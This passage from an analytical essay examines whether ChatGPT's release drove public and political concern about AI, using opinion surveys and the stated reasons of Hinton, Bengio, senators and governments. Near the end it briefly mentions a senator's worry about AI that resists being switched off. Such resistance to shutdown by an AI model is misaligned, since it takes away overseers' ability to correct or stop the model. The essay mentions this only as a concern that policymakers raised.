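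If Lemoine's account of the cancelled May launch is right, the affair may even have delayed public engagement, because the company responded to an insider's alarm by not releasing the system.

### What ChatGPT had that the others lacked

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between ChatGPT and the developer models of 2022. OpenAI released one of these, text-davinci-003, only a few days before ChatGPT, and had also trained it with RLHF. One participant in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* considered the two about equally good, and found ChatGPT "much more annoying". Yet hardly anyone outside the field noticed text-davinci-003. Because ChatGPT followed so soon, this is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with Christiano's view that easy access and a conversational design mattered more than the latest change in training.

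Another participant disagreed. This person had tested in several conversations how well the previous model, text-davinci-002, could pass for human, and had been unimpressed. Within hours of its release, ChatGPT seemed better. People might therefore have ignored a free web page that offered only the older models.

BlenderBot was free and conversational, but it still flopped. OpenAI's staff had it in mind when they doubted that ChatGPT would succeed. Christiano thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. Habryka thought the biggest problem had been stopping them from saying controversial things. Either would explain why nobody succeeded in 2020. But if Christiano was right, another company could more easily have had the same effect as OpenAI, because several companies had strong models by late 2022, while only OpenAI and Anthropic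 had much practice with RLHF. A participant in the same discussion offered some support for Christiano's view, pointing out that LaMDA, which Google had trained without RLHF, did not get stuck repeating itself in early 2022 as Bing's chatbot did a year later. The participant concluded that Microsoft had just trained its chatbot badly.

Character.AI did not set off a national conversation in the ten weeks or so before ChatGPT arrived, even though it was free, conversational, open to anyone, and built by the people who had built LaMDA. One explanation is that it offered entertainment, and chatting with an imitation of Socrates only shows people that computers can do impressions, while getting a passable essay or a working program from ChatGPT makes them think about schools and jobs. Publicity does not explain the difference, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT so quietly that many of its own employees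 did not realise it had happened, according to the account that Willison quoted.

Timing probably also helped ChatGPT. By November 2022, journalists and enthusiasts had been talking about generative AI for half a year because of the image generators. A chatbot launched in spring 2023 would have had an even readier audience, so ChatGPT's combination of free access, conversation, and enough ability to do people's homework would probably have worked then too.

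### Two to six months

In the mildest scenario, OpenAI skips the November launch and everything else goes ahead. That would plausibly have delayed broad public attention by two to six months, most likely three or four.

The range assumes that OpenAI sticks roughly to its plan for GPT-4 and the accompanying chatbots, that ordinary people can easily use one of those chatbots or Bing, and that they react much as they did to ChatGPT. The low end is ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when Bing actually launched. Three to four months corresponds to GPT-4's release. The high end allows for OpenAI taking longer without pressure from a rival, or charging for its chatbots at first because GPT-4 was expensive to run. ChatGPT already cost a few cents per conversation with a weaker model. A paid chatbot might have impressed professionals for months before schoolchildren discovered it.

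The estimate changes a great deal if OpenAI had neither offered the public a chatbot nor let Microsoft build one on its models. Google would then have been the strongest candidate to release one. It tended to present its AI work at its annual conference in May, so May 2023, a little under six months after ChatGPT's actual launch, is a plausible early date. If Google had again declined to release a chatbot, as it had since 2020, the launch could have slipped to May 2024. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than six to eighteen months, and a start-up such as Character.AI could have shortened the delay by making something more useful. The forum reader's estimate of six months is therefore slightly too long if OpenAI's other plans had gone ahead, and rather too short if they had not.

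Both ranges are for attention to AI in general. They are a much weaker guide to when people would have started to worry about extinction, because that depended on what scientists told them.

Google's history shows that removing OpenAI might not be enough to delay the technology itself by years. Meena predates GPT-3, and LaMDA was holding conversations by May 2021, so the low end of the forum guess of three to seven years looks more believable than the high end. But Google may have put more computing power into LaMDA because of GPT-3's success, in which case its progress was not independent of OpenAI's.

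### Why a world without public chatbots has no such estimate

If no company had offered chatbots to the public, there would have been no later release whose timing we could estimate. Between June 2020 and November 2022, the public had access to research papers and business products, and employees occasionally spoke out, but English speakers posted only about 100 tweets a day on the subject until image generators arrived. Attention to Lemoine's warning faded within months. This record suggests that public engagement could have stayed low for years.

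But the record covers only systems weaker than ChatGPT. As private systems improved, more employees would have had something alarming to describe, and some would have been harder to dismiss than an engineer who believed his chatbot had feelings. A company might have replaced thousands of workers, or an internal system might have caused an accident too large to hide. Any of these could have happened in 2024 or in 2030. The delay to the next product launch is fairly easy to estimate because companies had prototypes and plans, but leaks and accidents are unplanned, so their timing is harder to estimate.

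The effect of a delay would also have depended on why the companies held back. Google's and Anthropic's restraint lasted only until a competitor released a chatbot, so a years-long ban on public chatbots would have needed either a firm agreement between the companies or a law. A law would have meant that politicians had become worried about AI before the public had ever used it. An agreement might have stayed secret, and the public could then have known very little about AI until something went wrong.

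## What surveys show before and after ChatGPT

Surveys show how much opinion moved after ChatGPT's release, regardless of what a rival's chatbot might have done in its place. Pollsters had been asking people about AI for years before November 2022, and several repeated their questions afterwards. The size of the change they found depends on what they asked and when, because some of the "before" surveys were conducted almost a year before the release and others shortly after it.

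### Concern among Americans

The best-timed figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked Americans much the same question six times since 2021. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
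| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July – 6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

The December 2022 survey works as a "before" survey even though it began twelve days after ChatGPT's release. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, reported that views were "about the same" as in 2021, so the release had apparently not changed many minds yet. The survey had 11,004 respondents and a margin of error of 1.4 points. Concern rose by 14 points in the next seven and a half months, whereas chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 2 points between two surveys of that size.

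The 2021 question described AI in more detail, with speech and picture recognition as examples, so the first two figures are not perfectly comparable. The change in wording could hide a small upward trend, but probably not a large one.

Most of the increase came from people with mixed feelings. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who felt mainly excited fell by 5.

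Hearing more about AI doesn't by itself explain why people became more concerned about it in 2023. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), 33% of people had heard a lot about AI, up 7 points since December 2022. But in December, people who had heard a lot were less concerned (31%) than people who had heard a little (39%). If some people had just moved from the second group to the first and taken on its views, concern would have fallen slightly. Instead it rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and 19 points among people who had heard a little. People must have been hearing different things about AI in 2023, or drawing different conclusions from them.

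Concern about AI rose at every age between December 2022 and August 2023, by 13 points among adults under 30 and by 16 among those aged 65 and over. Overall concern then stopped rising and was still at 52% in June 2026, although AI had improved greatly. Although the total held steady, Pew Research Center found that concern fell from 59% to 52% among people aged 50 to 64 between 2023 and 2025 and rose from 42% to 47% among adults under 30.

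A single jump followed by a plateau fits the idea that the public learned something new in the first half of 2023 better than the idea that worry rises as the technology advances. But the question doesn't measure intensity, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

### Nervousness and acceptance in other countries

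Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) reports a survey of 22,816 adults in 31 countries between 26 May and 9 June 2023. On average, 52% said that products and services using AI made them nervous. In the 24 countries that Ipsos had also surveyed in December 2021, this share rose by an average of 12 points.

Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gives the changes by country. Nervousness rose in all 24 countries, from 1 point in South Africa and 3 in Japan and Spain to 24 in Italy, which had temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023. Ipsos interviewed 500 to 1,000 people in most countries, so Spain's 3-point rise could easily be due to chance. Chance could not explain rises in all 24 countries, although a change in how Ipsos ran its surveys everywhere could.

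People can become more nervous about AI without turning against it. Over the same period, the average share who thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose slightly, from 52% to 54%. The Dutch became 14 points more nervous and 10 points more likely to see a net benefit. This is consistent with the Dutch panel study, which found that people's views of ChatGPT's influence became slightly more positive during 2023. People also didn't feel much better informed, with 51% telling Ipsos they knew which products use AI, compared with 50% in 2021.

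Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) found a similar combination in the United States. Americans were about ten points less likely to view AI positively in 2023 than in 2021, though their knowledge of it had not changed.

A Swiss study asked about decisions instead of feelings. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and a fresh sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. They used quotas and weighting to make both samples resemble the Swiss population. Participants considered seven decisions that an AI system might make:

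- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing whom to interview for a job
- ending a patient's treatment
- releasing a prisoner

For each one, they rated how acceptable it would be for AI to decide, and they chose how best to divide the work between AI and people.

| Answer, averaged over the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
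|---|---|---|
| AI deciding is not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI deciding is rather unacceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| AI deciding is definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human should decide, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI may decide, but a human should check | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI should decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Most people wanted some collaboration between humans and AI in both years. The clearest change is the growth of outright refusal, on both questions.

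The result suggests that a chatbot changed how people felt about quite different uses of AI, such as deciding whether to release prisoners or setting insurance premiums. Alternatively, people's idea of AI may have changed between the surveys. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they gave both groups the same definition, with examples such as Amazon's Alexa and self-driving cars. By the second survey, fewer than 4% of respondents had never heard of ChatGPT, and 45% had tried it.

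University graduates' acceptance stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, but men's fell significantly only for loans.

The study covers AI risk only in the broad sense. Baumann and colleagues told participants to ignore "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films, so anyone who had come to fear such systems between 2022 and 2023 could not report it.

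In both studies, more than half the time between surveys passed before ChatGPT's release (about nine and a half of seventeen months for the Swiss surveys and about eleven of eighteen for the Ipsos surveys). Taken alone, either study might therefore reflect a change that had mostly happened by November 2022. The Pew surveys make that unlikely, at least in the United States, because concern there hardly changed between November 2021 and December 2022.

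### A longer baseline

The Monmouth University Polling Institute asked Americans about AI by telephone in spring 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT, and repeated the questions in the last week of January 2023. The figures below come from the institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and its 2023 release.

| | 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot about recent developments in AI | 12% | 35% |
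| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 44% | 55% |
| AI would do society more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |

Americans were already pessimistic about AI in 2015, and eight weeks after ChatGPT's release they were no more pessimistic on most questions. The share expecting more harm than good had hardly changed since 1987, when another polling firm put it at 39%.

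The 11-point rise in worry about AI's threat to humanity's existence between the 2015 and 2023 surveys is probably real. Monmouth reports a margin of error of 5.7 points for the 805 people it surveyed in 2023, after adjusting for how it selected and weighted them. The same adjustment gives a margin of about 5 points for the 1,005 people surveyed in 2015. With those margins, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 8 points.

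There is little reason to attribute the increase in worry to ChatGPT, because worry could have risen at any time between the 2015 and 2023 surveys. In both surveys, people who had heard a lot about recent developments were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, which would be odd if news about ChatGPT had caused the increase. Heavier reliance on technology doesn't explain it either. In 2015, people who relied on technology a great deal were the least worried (36%), and by 2023 there were more of them.

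The Monmouth figures are a reason to read the other surveys cautiously, because whether opinion appears to have changed can depend on the question asked. A pollster who had asked only about jobs, or only about whether AI would do more harm than good, would have concluded in early 2023 that ChatGPT had made no difference to public opinion.

### Naming AI as a cause of extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory's series measures how many Americans name AI unprompted among three possible causes of human extinction, a much narrower measure than concern about AI in daily life. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025, and it rose again in 2026.

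With only 300 people in each survey, the changes need checking against chance. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in two surveys, the standard error of the difference (roughly the size of a typical chance fluctuation) is

√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / 300]

For the first step, the standard error is √[(0.07 × 0.93 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 300], or about 2.4 percentage points. Researchers usually attribute a change to chance unless it is at least about two standard errors.

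| Period | Change | Standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 5 points | 2.4 points | 2.1 |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | 3 points | 2.8 points | 1.1 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 9 points | 3.2 points | 2.8 |

The first step, which most people would attribute to ChatGPT, is only just statistically significant. About 36 people named AI, up from about 21. The second step could easily be chance, and the third is fairly solid.

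The apparent jump after ChatGPT, the lull and the later rise could all reflect steady growth plus chance variation. If the true share had grown steadily from 7% to 24% over the three years, it would have been about 9% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. The Observatory found 12% and 15%, and chance could easily produce the 3-point gap in 2023. The data therefore can't show that the share rose unusually fast in the months after ChatGPT's release.

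The Observatory's series also has no figure from before ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT had raised the share from 3% to 7% in its first few weeks, the Observatory would have missed it. Pew's survey from the same month suggests that opinion had barely moved by then. But the Observatory recruits its participants through Prolific, a website for online research, and they may well have discovered ChatGPT earlier than most people.

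Prolific's users differ from other Americans in other ways too. One reader, commenting on a summary of the Observatory's earlier research, warned that they are quite liberal and quite educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Without weighting, the results may describe this group better than they describe the country. The title of the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* is therefore too strong, and the post itself says the 24% is not very meaningful on its own. The trend is more informative than the level, if Prolific kept attracting similar people.

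Readers of that post also objected to the question, because someone can know about the danger from AI and still think three other catastrophes more likely. The Observatory replied that most people find human extinction almost absurd, so hardly anyone has three other causes in mind.

A YouGov poll counts against that reply. In spring 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. A follow-up found at least four other possible causes of extinction that concerned more people, so someone seriously worried about AI could still leave it out of their top three. AI can also move up the list without anyone becoming more afraid of it, if people stop thinking about pandemics or nuclear war.

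The limit of three answers can't fully explain the gap between YouGov's 46% and the Observatory's 12% in April 2023. Many people say a danger concerns them once a pollster mentions it, but wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

The risks people name depend a good deal on what they have just read or watched. In an early experiment, the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, 500 Americans and Dutch people answered the same kind of question before and after a single news article or video about the danger of AI. Afterwards, an average of 40% ranked AI higher than before or named it for the first time. There was no comparison group, and participants could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. Even so, a measure that one video can move this much will go up whenever AI is in the news, and some of the increase may disappear when coverage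 declines.

### Attention in the press and on Twitter

Awareness of ChatGPT is the only kind of engagement that ChatGPT certainly caused. A Monmouth poll found that 60% of Americans had heard of products like it by the end of January 2023. In October and November of that year, a University of Toronto survey cited by the Stanford AI Index found that 63% of people across 21 countries knew of ChatGPT, from 43% in Poland to 82% in India.

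Attention to AI in general had been growing for much longer. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) review a study of three decades of *New York Times* articles, which found that interest in AI grew after 2009. Worries about loss of control became more common in the later years, though the coverage was generally more positive than negative. Another study they review built an index of "AI anxiety" from newspaper headlines and found that newspapers published more about AI after ChatGPT's release, in a more negative tone.

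Baumann and colleagues found that AI's share of Swiss news tripled during the boom in generative AI. The number of parliamentary interventions on AI also rose sharply. That count is the closest measure of political action in the evidence here, but it doesn't show whether members of parliament wanted to restrict AI or fund it.

Baumann and colleagues suspect that news stories about chatbots' errors and biases helped turn the Swiss against AI. Of these studies, only the Dutch one tested such a link directly. Dubèl and colleagues collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that 11 Dutch news outlets published between January and October 2023. Software classified each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then combined these results with survey participants' accounts of the news they followed, to see whether people who had seen more negative coverage became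 more negative themselves.

Awareness of ChatGPT spread quickly, but neither the press nor the participants showed clear signs of panic. Exposure to the news ultimately made no difference to how people judged ChatGPT's influence on society.

This weakens the suspicion about Swiss news but doesn't refute it. The Dutch survey started a month or more after the release, so it may have missed the period when first impressions formed. People who read little news also hear about it from those who read more, which would make the two groups look alike even if the coverage mattered. And the Dutch participants judged ChatGPT, while the Swiss judged AI that decides on loans and medical treatment.

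*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of early reactions, analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million people in 117 countries, from the day of its release to 1 February 2023. The tone became more critical over those two months. This could mean that people tried ChatGPT, liked it, and then began to have doubts.

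Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that the discussion became more critical on average mainly because the people posting had changed. People whose jobs rely on programming or mathematics joined early and tended to be enthusiastic, while people who write for a living tended to join later and were more sceptical. Those who had posted from the start mostly kept their opinions.

A change in who is speaking can't explain Pew's result in the same way, because Pew samples from the whole adult population each time, including people who never post anything. Some Americans must have changed their minds between December 2022 and August 2023. The tweets can't show when, because the data end before Bing's chat mode and GPT-4 appeared. They also provide no baseline from before ChatGPT's release, since they are all about ChatGPT.

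### What before-and-after figures cannot show

The effect of ChatGPT's release on public opinion is the change that took place minus the change that would have taken place without the release. Surveys measure the first change, but any estimate of the second is guesswork.

The simplest guess is that, without ChatGPT, earlier trends would have continued. Pew's concern figure rose by 1 point in the thirteen months before December 2022. At that pace, it would have risen by less than 1 point by August 2023, leaving more than 13 points of the actual 14-point rise to other causes. But two surveys with different wording are weak evidence of a trend, and concern might have risen faster even without ChatGPT. AI was about to improve whether or not OpenAI released a chatbot in November, and the image generators of 2022 had already started a public argument about AI-made art.

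Other events in 2023 make ChatGPT's effect harder to isolate. Bing's strange behaviour, GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Senate hearing all came between Pew's two surveys, and the extinction statement appeared while Ipsos was still interviewing people. These events count as part of ChatGPT's effect only to the extent that ChatGPT caused them. Google's rush to launch Bard clearly counts, but GPT-4 mostly doesn't because OpenAI had planned to release it in early 2023 anyway. The pause letter partly counts, since its signatories were reacting both to GPT-4 and to the race that ChatGPT had set off. We can't tell from a survey in August 2023 how much each event contributed to the 14-point change.

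Researchers had no comparison group that had never heard of ChatGPT but was otherwise the same, so they couldn't subtract the change in that group's opinions from the change in everyone else's. Ipsos found that nervousness rose by widely different amounts across countries, but those countries also have different newspapers, job markets and governments. Comparing people who used ChatGPT with people who didn't has its own problems, including that both groups had seen the same headlines.

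Even a perfect estimate of ChatGPT's effect would not show whether the release made a lasting difference. Suppose OpenAI had released nothing in November, and chatbots built on GPT-4 had caught the public's attention in mid-March instead. Pew's survey would have started four and a half months after that launch, rather than eight months after ChatGPT's. It might have found concern at 48% or at 52%, and the difference could well have vanished by August 2024. Surveys a year apart can hardly detect a delay of three or four months. They would clearly show a delay of eighteen months, but only if we could compare results from both the actual and the hypothetical world, which we can't.

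## What moved scientists and politicians

Nobody can tell from polls whether the public would have become concerned without ChatGPT, but the people who put AI risk on the public agenda in 2023 have described what changed their own minds. If products that anyone could use persuaded them, famous scientists might not have warned of extinction without those products, but if laboratory research or private demonstrations did, they might have raised the alarm anyway.

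### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton had worked on neural networks, the approach behind modern AI, for about 50 years when he announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google. For nearly all that time he assumed the brain learned better than any computer model of it. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he gave three reasons for changing his mind.

Hinton was moved partly by PaLM, Google's unreleased language model. He used jokes to test whether a program understood anything, and PaLM could explain why his were funny. He was also moved by how much knowledge systems like ChatGPT seemed to contain. They seemed to have thousands of times more than any person, with about a trillion connections compared with the brain's 100 trillion. On those figures, each connection holds at least 100,000 times as much knowledge, which suggested to him that the machines had a better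 way of learning. Nobody can measure common-sense knowledge that precisely, but the gap would be large even if he was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Hinton's third reason, which came to him only a couple of months before the interview, was that thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned by copying their connection strengths. He estimated that the copies could share trillions of bits a second, while people talking to each other share a few hundred. *Geoffrey Hinton*, an anonymous web page of his remarks, quotes him as crediting this insight to his research at Google on analog language models, which would use much less power. Trying to do without digital hardware apparently made him see its advantages. The page doesn't identify the interview it quotes, so it is weak evidence, but the remark fits his third reason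 well.

Only the second reason involves a public product, and Hinton could have made much the same comparison with Google's own models. His change of mind therefore depended little on public release. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), an interview from the same month, he mentioned PaLM and not ChatGPT when asked what had changed.

Hinton's warning found an audience partly because of ChatGPT. He told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he left Google because he was old, and used the opportunity to warn people about extinction in particular, since many were dismissing it as science fiction. The PBS interviewer asked him to explain ChatGPT and Bard to viewers, and would have had less reason to invite a retiring scientist to discuss an unreleased program that understood jokes. ChatGPT's release also caused some of what he warned about. He told Lazarus that Google had behaved responsibly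 by holding its chatbots back, but had "no choice" once OpenAI gave ChatGPT to Microsoft.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio's case is the best evidence that public release changed an important scientist's mind, because he had already heard the argument about AI risk and it had not moved him. He read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about the danger of losing control of advanced AI, before its publication in 2019. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he understood the argument intellectually but still felt good about his work. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that society would enjoy many benefits well before then.

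When ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, though, he was increasingly impressed by its command of language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed obvious progress in deliberate reasoning, which he calls "system 2" abilities, apparently without any fundamental change in design. He now estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He gave the same explanation to the US Senate in July 2023, saying that the "giant leap" made by systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others (Senate Judiciary Committee).

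Bengio's case depends on public release. He was one of the world's leading AI researchers and could read any paper on GPT-3 or PaLM, but he says it was ChatGPT that started to change his estimate. His research also contributed, because he had spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that might supply the missing reasoning. This gave him unusual grounds for thinking the remaining gap could close soon.

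If OpenAI had skipped the November launch and gone straight to GPT-4 in early 2023, that model would probably have startled him at least as much. But Time reported that adjusting took him all winter and much of the spring. If he had started three or four months later, he might not have been ready to sign the pause letter in March or the extinction statement in May, and each would have lacked one of its most respected signatories.

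### The pause letter and the extinction statement

When WNYC Studios asked Bengio how the pause letter came about, he cited the unexpected and rapid improvement in "AI systems like ChatGPT and then GPT-4". He signed the letter but did not organise it, though its text supports his account. It demanded a halt at GPT-4's level, which would have meant nothing to the public before GPT-4 appeared.

Public releases only partly explain the letter. Its organisers were concerned before ChatGPT, but their timing and their demand depended on those releases. Since GPT-4 was coming in early 2023 anyway, a similar letter could well have appeared that year without ChatGPT. The organisers would have had less of a race to object to, and would probably have gathered fewer signatures than the roughly 27,000 that Brown reported in May in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

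Hinton did not sign the letter calling for a pause. He told PBS that a pause was "completely unrealistic" because AI would be too useful in fields such as medicine for anyone to stop it, but that the letter might have been a sensible way to get media attention.

The reasons for the extinction statement's timing are harder to establish. In Meyer's report, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said the statement was short because longer ones can bury their message and "people might object to small details", but he did not explain why it came out in May. One likely reason is that Hinton had become available. Meyer noted that Hinton had held back from criticising any company while he worked at Google. Altman had also just told the Senate that AI could go badly wrong, so he risked little by signing.

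The one-sentence statement on extinction is also a mixed case, though it depended less on public chatbots than the pause letter did. The heads of the leading laboratories would have known what their systems could do without ChatGPT. Some other signatories had reasons unrelated to chatbots. The environmentalist Bill McKibben said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that people would deal with one of these problems in time. The public release of chatbots probably made signing more comfortable for people outside the field, such as a law professor and a former president of Estonia, because newspapers were by then discussing the subject every day.

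### Members of Congress

Senator Hawley's remark that the May 2023 hearing could not have happened a year earlier is among the most direct testimony of this kind. Senator Blumenthal opened the same hearing by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a clone of his voice, which software had produced from his Senate speeches. He called the result impressive but said he kept wondering what would have happened if it had endorsed Vladimir Putin or a Ukrainian surrender (Senate Judiciary Committee).

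ChatGPT wrote the text for that demonstration, but the cloned voice was arguably more frightening because it could have deceived people no matter who wrote its lines. Any speechwriter could have produced the text. Still, Blumenthal was speaking to an audience that already knew what ChatGPT was. He said the public had been fascinated for months by GPT, DALL-E and similar tools.

The senators also had a motive unrelated to chatbots. They thought Congress had failed to regulate social media, and they did not want to repeat the mistake. Blumenthal said so in May, and in July Hawley complained that during his time in the Senate there had been plenty of talk about large technology companies and "absolutely zero movement". They could have applied this lesson to any new technology that voters had noticed. Voters noticed AI because of ChatGPT, so the hearing depended on its public release.

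Blumenthal's concern with loss of control has a different origin. In May his biggest worry was jobs. By July he was talking about possible human extinction and wanted the government to fund research into countermeasures against AI that resists being switched off. ChatGPT had not changed enough in those ten weeks to explain the shift. But by then the extinction statement had appeared, and Blumenthal had read written testimony from Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, which he said reinforced the nightmares (Senate Judiciary Committee). He also reported that when he told people about AI's benefits, the "science fiction image" of a machine out of control riveted their attention. Public release seems to have led to the hearings, and scientists then changed which danger the chairman talked about.

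### The White House and the British government

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, with standards for testing systems' security and guidance on labelling AI-made content. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told Fortune (2023) that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, bad AI poetry, and voice cloning that needed only three seconds of someone's speech to fake a whole conversation. He had also discussed AI at two meetings with his cabinet and two with his science advisers, and had questioned company executives.

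The president also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that the order was months in the making and that, according to Reed, he was alarmed before he saw the film. Such stories call for caution because a film makes a much better anecdote than four meetings with advisers, so people are more likely to repeat it.

Biden's case is mixed. Chatbots can account for the poetry, but the images and voices came from different kinds of AI. A president also doesn't need a public website to see what AI can do, because officials can show him in the Oval Office. The government already had some institutions for AI policy, including a National AI Advisory Committee established in 2022. The months of meetings are easier to attribute to ChatGPT, since presidents don't usually spend that much time on a technology the public isn't asking about.

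The British government was interested in extreme AI risks before public chatbots became popular. Its national AI strategy of September 2021 promised to take seriously the long-term risk from AGI whose aims differ from people's. The promise had little visible effect at the time. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account mentioned existential threats. In June he announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research, and in November he hosted the Bletchley summit.

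The evidence from Britain is also mixed. Officials knew about the danger in 2021, and DeepMind's headquarters were in London, so ministers could have asked for a briefing in any year. But they moved quickly only after ChatGPT was released. The delay between the 2021 strategy and the 2023 summit is a reason to doubt that having informed officials is enough for a government to act quickly.

### Whether regulation was feasible before ChatGPT

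A forum participant, who disclosed working for OpenAI as a conflict of interest, proposed that people take AI risk seriously in proportion to how seriously they take AGI. This would explain most of these cases. Hinton and Bengio, for example, started to care more about the risk once AGI seemed closer to them. The participant concluded that the wave of interest in regulation probably wasn't feasible until after ChatGPT, and thought that safety researchers, including the participant, had been too pessimistic about OpenAI's gradual releases.

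The rule fits the two scientists well. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton said he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and worrying about it could wait, and that most people don't think about the problem "until it gets close".

But even if officials had to take AGI seriously before they would regulate it, the conclusion doesn't follow, because something other than ChatGPT might have persuaded them. PaLM did the most to persuade Hinton, and Altman thinks only GPT-4 persuaded the world at large. The rule implies only that regulation had to wait until people believed in AGI, and another product might have convinced them a few months later.

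The participant acknowledged exceptions in both directions. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, often take AGI very seriously but worry little about it. Russell, who worried early, told the Senate in July 2023 that most of his work over the previous decade had been on keeping control of machines more powerful than people, and that Alan Turing had warned of the problem in 1951. He compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival.

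Argument alone was enough to move Russell, but people like him are probably rare. Bengio was highly qualified to judge the argument, yet he finished Russell's book and carried on as before. If it took a working system to move Bengio, a legislator with no technical background was unlikely to act on the book.

The European Union's AI Act is stronger evidence against the claim. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, so regulating AI was plainly feasible by then. The proposal mainly covered particular uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, which people can worry about without believing in AGI. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the member states' governments agreed on a version that also covered general-purpose AI, which they had evidently negotiated before ChatGPT came out.

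Rules for the most capable models came later, in the Act's final text, which was agreed after a year of public argument about chatbots and puts extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk". In 2025 Hinton still thought the European rules were not designed for most of the threats, and he objected that they exempt military uses (The Singju Post (2025)). The claim about feasibility is therefore wrong for AI risk broadly defined, but plausible for extinction and loss of control.

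Another participant in the same discussion suggested a different obstacle, the lack of any policy that seemed likely to help. This was the main reason they had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021. In their view, people who wanted influence often had no clear idea what they would do with it. If that difficulty was common, the years before ChatGPT were unproductive partly because specialists had little to ask for, and greater public interest alone would not have fixed that. The participant had since come to think that events had alarmed a good number of people more than "business as usual" would have, and that this had changed what was politically possible.

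### Tidy memories and private demonstrations

This evidence relies on people's accounts of their own thinking, and those accounts vary. In 2023, Hinton named ChatGPT as one of three reasons he changed his mind. By 2025, in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said that things changed for the general population when ChatGPT came out, and for him when he realised that digital intelligence was superior. The later account is neater and may be more accurate, but he gave the earlier one much closer to the event.

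Accounts of Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT also differ. Time called it "visceral", whereas Bengio wrote that he began by looking for its mistakes and was impressed over the following month or two. Both can be partly right, since a profile compresses months into a sentence. Bengio's version fits scientists' image of themselves as people who weigh evidence, while Time's is more dramatic.

The setting also affects what people mention. A witness who wants senators to follow an argument will naturally pick a system the senators have used, so Bengio's reference to ChatGPT at the hearing is weaker evidence than his longer written account. Hawley had a reason to stress how suddenly the technology had arrived, because that helped explain why Congress had not acted. People can report what impressed them, but they have no special knowledge of what would have impressed them if that event had never happened.

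Private demonstrations might have persuaded leaders without any public release. The one good example comes from Anthropic, which spent six months working with biosecurity experts on whether AI could help people make biological weapons. It found that existing systems could supply some of the missing steps, though unreliably. Amodei told the Senate that the company had briefed a number of US officials, who all found the results "disquieting" (Senate Judiciary Committee). The officials did not need to use a chatbot to be worried by these results, and the public could not have discovered them by using one.

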